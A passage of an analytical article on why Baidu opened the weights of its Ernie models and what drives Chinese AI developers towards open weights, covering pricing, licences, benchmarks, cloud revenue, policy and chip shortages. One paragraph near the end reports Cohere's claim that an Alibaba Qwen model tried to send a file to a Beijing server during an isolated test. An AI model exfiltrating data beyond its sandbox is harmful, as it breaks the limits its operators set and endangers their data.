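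Baidu pre-trained the model on 33.5 trillion tokens and left any further training to the developers and researchers who download it.

Along with the weights, Baidu published a long technical description and software for running the model, according to 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026). Baidu described the training data in some detail. The code in that data, for example, included programmers' reviews of each other's work and fixes that had passed automated tests. But as in 2025, Baidu did not publish the data itself.

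The licence was less open than before. Baidu wrote its own, the ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base Model License Agreement v1.0, so companies cannot assume it gives them the same rights as Apache 2.0.

### Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview

Six days later Baidu released a post-trained version, Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview. At first developers could use it only through Baidu's cloud platform, as reported in TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026), but Baidu said it would publish the weights. It released them on 24 November under Apache 2.0, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). Baidu was the only seller of this model for 13 days, compared with 15 weeks for Ernie 4.5.

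The Preview is the more finished model, and its licence is more permissive than the Base model's. A company that wants to adapt Ernie 5.5 Flash for its own work can start from the Preview and avoid Baidu's special terms. The Base licence matters more to researchers who need a model without post-training, for instance to compare post-training methods.

The Preview costs 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens through the API at peak times, and half as much off-peak, according to 雷峰网's *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌* (2026). Baidu also halved these prices for a limited period. Without that discount, the peak price is two and a half times what Baidu charged for Ernie 4.5 Turbo in April 2025. Other cloud companies can now also host the model, and may charge less.

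People who run the model themselves may not match Baidu's speed. Baidu's API produces more than 200 tokens a second for each user. The company ran ERNIE Evolve, its automated research system, for about a week to tune the model for its own P800 chips. Baidu said this made the model generate text about six times as fast in one setup. People who use other chips have to do their own tuning. They also need about 200 gigabytes of memory for the most compressed version and almost 700 for the full-precision version.

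### How good is the Preview?

Baidu tested the Preview on 20 benchmarks. Local Model Watch's *Baidu、280BのMoE言語モデル「ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview」公開* (2026) shows 13 of them, with scores for four other Chinese models. Ernie came first on four benchmarks, one for coding and three for office work such as editing spreadsheets. On most of the others it was close behind the leader.

Small differences in these scores mean little, because the results depend heavily on how a developer runs the test. On APEX-Agents, another test of office work, Baidu's table gives DeepSeek's model two scores, 69.8 and 43.9, apparently because DeepSeek and Baidu each ran it. Ernie scored 64.2, which is clearly below the first score and far above the second.

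The Preview ranked second among open models and fourth among Chinese models on CodeArena's web development ranking, according to 钛媒体's *实测百度文心5.5 Flash Preview*. In its own tests, the outlet praised the speed and visual design of the web pages and games the model built, but thought complicated movements in its videos needed work. The model handles only text, so it made the videos by writing code.

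### Is there a larger, closed Ernie 5.5?

Developers usually give the name Flash to the faster, cheaper models in a family, which suggests that Baidu has or plans a larger Ernie 5.5. It does not appear to have announced one by early December 2026. The only new general-purpose model at its annual conference on 12 November was Flash Preview, according to 新华网's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026). Baidu also launched two specialised Ernie models, one for fast reasoning and one for facial expressions, and offered both to business customers through its API.

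Sun Tianxiang, who took over Baidu's work on foundation models in July 2026, told the conference that his team hoped to drop the word "Preview" from the model's name soon. Sun previously led development of MOSS, one of China's first open chatbots.

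## Does competition push Chinese developers towards open weights?

DeepSeek's success could have led Baidu to open Ernie by making a closed Ernie less profitable or by showing Baidu that open models attract users. Which of these happened affects what to expect from other Chinese developers, because a company that opens models only under pressure will keep some of them closed.

### Pressure and learning

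Competition pushes developers towards open weights by lowering prices. As an invented example, suppose that processing a million tokens with a closed model costs a company $1 and it charges $4. A rival then publishes the weights of a comparable model, and cloud companies sell access to it for $1.20. The first company now has to charge about the same, which cuts its profit from $3 to about 20 cents, so it has little left to lose by publishing its own weights. If it keeps them closed, developers may build on the rival's model instead.

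This argument depends on open and closed models competing for the same customers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) supports this assumption with data from one marketplace, where the balance between open and closed models shifted with their relative prices and capabilities.

A simpler explanation is that Baidu copied DeepSeek, which had shown that an open model could win a huge number of users. This is close to the reason Li gave in February 2025, and it could be true even if Ernie's profits had not fallen.

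A company responding to competitive pressure would open the models that rivals' open models already match and keep the rest closed. If it had instead learned that openness wins users, it would open its best model even if no rival had matched it, because the best model attracts the most attention.

### What did Baidu open?

| Model | Comparable open model? | Expected under pressure | Expected from learning | What Baidu did |
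|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | Yes, DeepSeek V3 | Open | Open | Opened it |
| Ernie X1 | Yes, DeepSeek R1 | Open | Open | Kept it closed |
| Ernie 5.0 | Only in part | Unclear | Open | Kept it closed |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash | Yes, several | Open | Open | Opened it |

Ernie 5.0 is the best evidence against the learning explanation, because it was Baidu's flagship and Baidu did not open it. In November 2026, Baidu's *ERNIE-5.5-Flash* page on Hugging Face listed five collections of open models, including one for reading text in images, but did not list Ernie 5.0 or 5.1.

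Competitive pressure better explains Baidu's decision to keep Ernie 5.0 closed, though not completely. When Baidu launched the model in November 2025, few open models could produce text, images, video and audio, so Baidu had something unusual to sell. By the end of July 2026, the start-up Moonshot AI had published the weights of Kimi K3, which is even larger than Ernie 5.0, but Baidu still kept its model closed. Perhaps it thought that releasing the weights of an ageing model would attract little attention.

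Ernie X1 fits neither explanation, because DeepSeek had already given away a comparable reasoning model and X1 was the best one Baidu had.

The open release of Ernie 5.5 Flash fits the competitive pressure explanation well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Tencent's Hy3-preview and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 were similar in size and already had open weights. In Baidu's tests, the base version of Ernie 5.5 Flash beat DeepSeek's on two programming benchmarks and scored slightly lower on a test of factual knowledge, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). With such a close free substitute available, Baidu could not have earned much by keeping its model closed. But learning would also explain the decision if Flash is Baidu's best current model, and Baidu has not announced a larger Ernie 5.5.

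Baidu's delay until 2025 is evidence that it learned from other developers' experience. Alibaba's open models and the 2024 price war had already reduced what Baidu could earn from a closed Ernie, but Baidu did not announce that it would open the models until DeepSeek became famous. Either open models had to improve before Baidu would switch, or Baidu had to see one succeed.

A milder version of the learning explanation is that Baidu concluded open models are good advertising but kept its best models for paying customers. Competitive pressure would have led to almost the same releases, so Baidu's record is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Both probably played a part.

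One company's decision also cannot show what would have happened without DeepSeek. In early 2025 Baidu's inference costs and advertising revenue were falling, and its chatbot was losing to rivals. Any of these could have contributed to the decision. Even if competition changed Baidu's policy, other companies might react differently.

### What did analysts say?

Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the June 2025 release a major surprise because Baidu had always favoured closed models. Su said DeepSeek had proven that "open-source models can be as competitive and reliable as proprietary ones", according to SiliconANGLE's *China's Baidu declares war on OpenAI and others* (2025). This fits both explanations, because a good open model reduces what a closed rival can earn and shows other companies that an open model can succeed.

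Alec Strasmore of Epic Loot, an AI advisory firm, called the release "a declaration of war on pricing". Open weights allow other cloud companies to undercut Baidu, but Baidu had already cut its prices sharply in April, before it published any weights.

SiliconANGLE also suggested that Baidu might be taking advantage of DeepSeek's difficulty in getting enough Nvidia chips to finish its next reasoning model. This might have made June a good time for the release, but it cannot explain the decision, which Baidu had announced in February.

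Sean Ren, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, said that each time a major lab opens a powerful model "it raises the bar for the entire industry", according to ETCentric's *Baidu Delivers AI Updates to Search, Open-Sources Ernie 4.5*. If so, each release adds to the pressure on companies whose models are still closed. Baidu's release probably added little, since few developers downloaded the largest Ernie 4.5 models.

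When Baidu opened Ernie 5.5 Flash Base in November 2026, ChinaTechNews reported that unnamed industry observers saw the move as a response to domestic competition.

### Other Chinese developers

Moonshot AI's first Kimi model is the clearest example of a closed model failing to attract attention. The response was so poor that the company decided to open later models, according to the blog Interconnected. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own platform in July 2026 and published the weights later that month.

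The release of Kimi K3 is hard to explain by competitive pressure, because Moonshot was giving away its best model, which was also one of the strongest in the world. In Moonshot's benchmarks, K3 generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, though below Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

But a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs an agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to K3. Interconnected expects Moonshot to get a share of the revenue from some of these deals. Companies can still run the model for their own staff without paying. A licence like this reduces the cost of opening a model, because the developer can earn something when other companies host it.

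Alibaba has been less consistent. It began opening Qwen models in 2023, but has also tried offering its most advanced model only through its own cloud. On 3 August 2026, soon after Moonshot published K3's weights, Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max and said it would publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). The timing suggests pressure from Moonshot, although Alibaba may have planned the release earlier.

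On 16 November, Alibaba, which had long promoted open models, launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept it closed. It promised smaller versions of the series soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Eight days later Baidu, which had formerly championed closed models, published the weights of a smaller model, Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview.

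Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed even though the model was not clearly ahead of its competitors. In *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, Stan (2026) reports that Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, just above Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, it scored only 48.5, while Opus 5.5 scored 59.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

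Closing the model did not allow Alibaba to raise its prices either. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, 25% less than the $2 and $6 Alibaba had charged overseas customers for Qwen3.8-Max, which it had promised to open. This supports the part of the pressure argument that says competition limits what a closed model can earn, but Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, which goes against the claim that this pressure leads developers to open their weights.

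Huawei opened two of its Pangu models on 30 June 2025, the same day that Baidu opened Ernie 4.5. Huawei also makes AI chips, so it benefits when developers adopt models that run well on them.

ByteDance faced the same competition from DeepSeek but kept the models behind its Doubao chatbot closed in 2025, although it released the weights of a smaller one, Seed-OSS. In June 2025 Doubao had 83 million monthly users, more than three times as many as Ernie. A company that copied the most popular Chinese chatbot would have kept its best models closed. ByteDance probably also felt less pressure to release their weights, because most people who choose a chatbot do not care whether they can download them.

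### Do companies that trail open more of their models?

TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) reports that Baidu's management said in August 2026 that Ernie would return to the top tier of the AI industry, which implies that it had fallen out. Three months later Baidu opened Ernie 5.5 Flash. If companies generally open more when they are behind, this release would be an ordinary example.

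The best statistical evidence comes from Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*. Using a Stanford University dataset of language models, Habibi estimated the equation

y = α + β(Q − Q\*) + γX + ε.

Here y is 1 if the developer opened the model and 0 if not. Q is the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge marked out of 100, and Q\* is the score of the best open model at the time. X stands for other characteristics that might matter, and ε for everything the equation leaves out. The main coefficient, β, measures how the chance of opening a model changes with its lead over that open model.

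Habibi found that a ten-point lead was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of opening a model. For example, a developer with a 50% chance of opening a model when it had no lead would have about a 40% chance with a ten-point lead. This is what we would expect if competitive pressure pushes developers towards open weights.

The result may not carry over to China in 2026. The ten leading developers in the data are all Western, and the data predate DeepSeek's R1. The result is also only a correlation. The companies that could afford to train the strongest models may have kept them closed for other reasons, such as concerns about safety. Repeating the test with MMLU would not be useful today, because Ernie 5.5 Flash Base scored 93.3 and no model can score ten points higher.

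Habibi also found that large technology companies were 20% more likely to open a model than other businesses. The proposed reason is that a company with many products gains when outsiders improve the technology those products use, while a smaller company depends more on selling access to the model. Baidu has many products that use Ernie, but it also had them in 2024, when it kept Ernie closed.

In theory, competition can push a developer towards or away from openness, depending on how close the race is. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a developer that chooses how open to make its model and then faces a rival in a second round. If the developer is certain to lose that round, its profit is proportional to 1 + η, where η is its level of openness, so it does best by being as open as possible. A developer that is certain to win also earns more by being more open. Holding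 back makes sense when the race is close enough for openness to help the rival win.

A company that falls further behind will not necessarily open more of its models. Baidu kept Ernie 5.0 and 5.1 closed even while its management was talking about returning to the top tier. Moonshot opened its model even though it was one of the strongest in China.

### Selling cloud services

A company can give away a model and make money by renting out the computers that run it. Alibaba charges customers who use its models on Alibaba Cloud, but those who run its open models in their own data centres generally pay no model fees, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). Alibaba has also given developers free computing power through ModelScope, its model-sharing site. ModelScope had 4.4 million developers by mid-2024, according to Caixin's *China Debates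 Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024).

Baidu has a similar opportunity. TechNode reported that its revenue from renting out cloud GPUs rose 283% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. But customers may be renting the GPUs to run other models, so this figure doesn't show that Ernie brought them in.

Alibaba seems to have been bothered that other companies can also host its open models. In August 2026 it was reportedly planning to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from its next open model, even when they ran it outside Alibaba Cloud. Cloud sales help explain how Baidu could afford to change its policy, but not why it did so when it did, since it already had a cloud business in 2024.

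Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, suggest that AI companies open their models for long-term gains. In their model of the market, companies first choose how open to be, and application developers then choose which company's AI model to use. When application developers adapt an open model, its owner can learn from their work and improve the next version, which attracts more developers. Using data from Hugging Face, Jamison and Yu estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term costs, and concluded that long-term gains must make up the difference.

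However, their method assumes that companies choose the most profitable level of openness, so it counts anything that short-term income cannot explain as a long-term gain. Some of that could instead reflect prestige, government approval or pressure from rivals. If Baidu was hoping for feedback from developers, the modest downloads of Ernie 4.5 suggest it did not get much.

### Government encouragement

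China's leaders have publicly supported open models. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but has allowed them to continue.

But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading Xi's speech as unconditional support. Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and the phrase about open source goes back to a government plan from 2017. Official encouragement therefore long predates Baidu's change of policy, and it did not stop Baidu from keeping Ernie closed in 2024, or Alibaba from closing Qwen4-Max four months after Xi's speech.

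The Chinese government may also become less supportive of open weights. Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, thinks China may decide that the most capable models are too dangerous to release openly because they could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). Competition would then matter much less, because companies could no longer open their best models.

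### Limited chips

US export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips since 2022. A company that lacks the chips to serve all its customers can publish its weights and let other companies run the model. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions in July 2026, three days after launching Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that opening a model "unlock[s] all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. Chan thinks that the compute shortage makes open weights more attractive, but that it does not fully explain why Chinese developers publish them.

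A shortage of computing power explains Baidu's choices less well than Moonshot's, because Baidu designs its own AI chips and rents out computing power to other companies. A shortage would also give Baidu the strongest reason to open its largest models, which need the most hardware. Instead, it kept the huge Ernie 5.0 closed and opened Ernie 5.5 Flash, which is much cheaper to run.

### Reputation abroad

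Open weights can make a little-known company famous. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers there began using its Kimi models, and K3 later reached the front page of the New York Times, according to Interconnected. Webster adds that attention can help Chinese start-ups find investors and staff, and that Qwen users may buy more from Chinese cloud companies. By October 2026 more companies overseas were turning to open models, according to an AI investor cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals*.

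Open models can also attract unwelcome attention. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that one of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment, Stan reported. Cohere sells competing models, so it has an interest in making Qwen look unsafe, but such reports could still discourage foreign customers.

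A better reputation abroad was probably not Baidu's main aim in opening Ernie models, or it would have opened Ernie 5.0 too. It still had a lot to gain from one, because few people outside China knew its brand. It published Ernie on Hugging Face and described Ernie 5.5 Flash Base in English as well as Chinese, so it was clearly trying to reach foreign developers.
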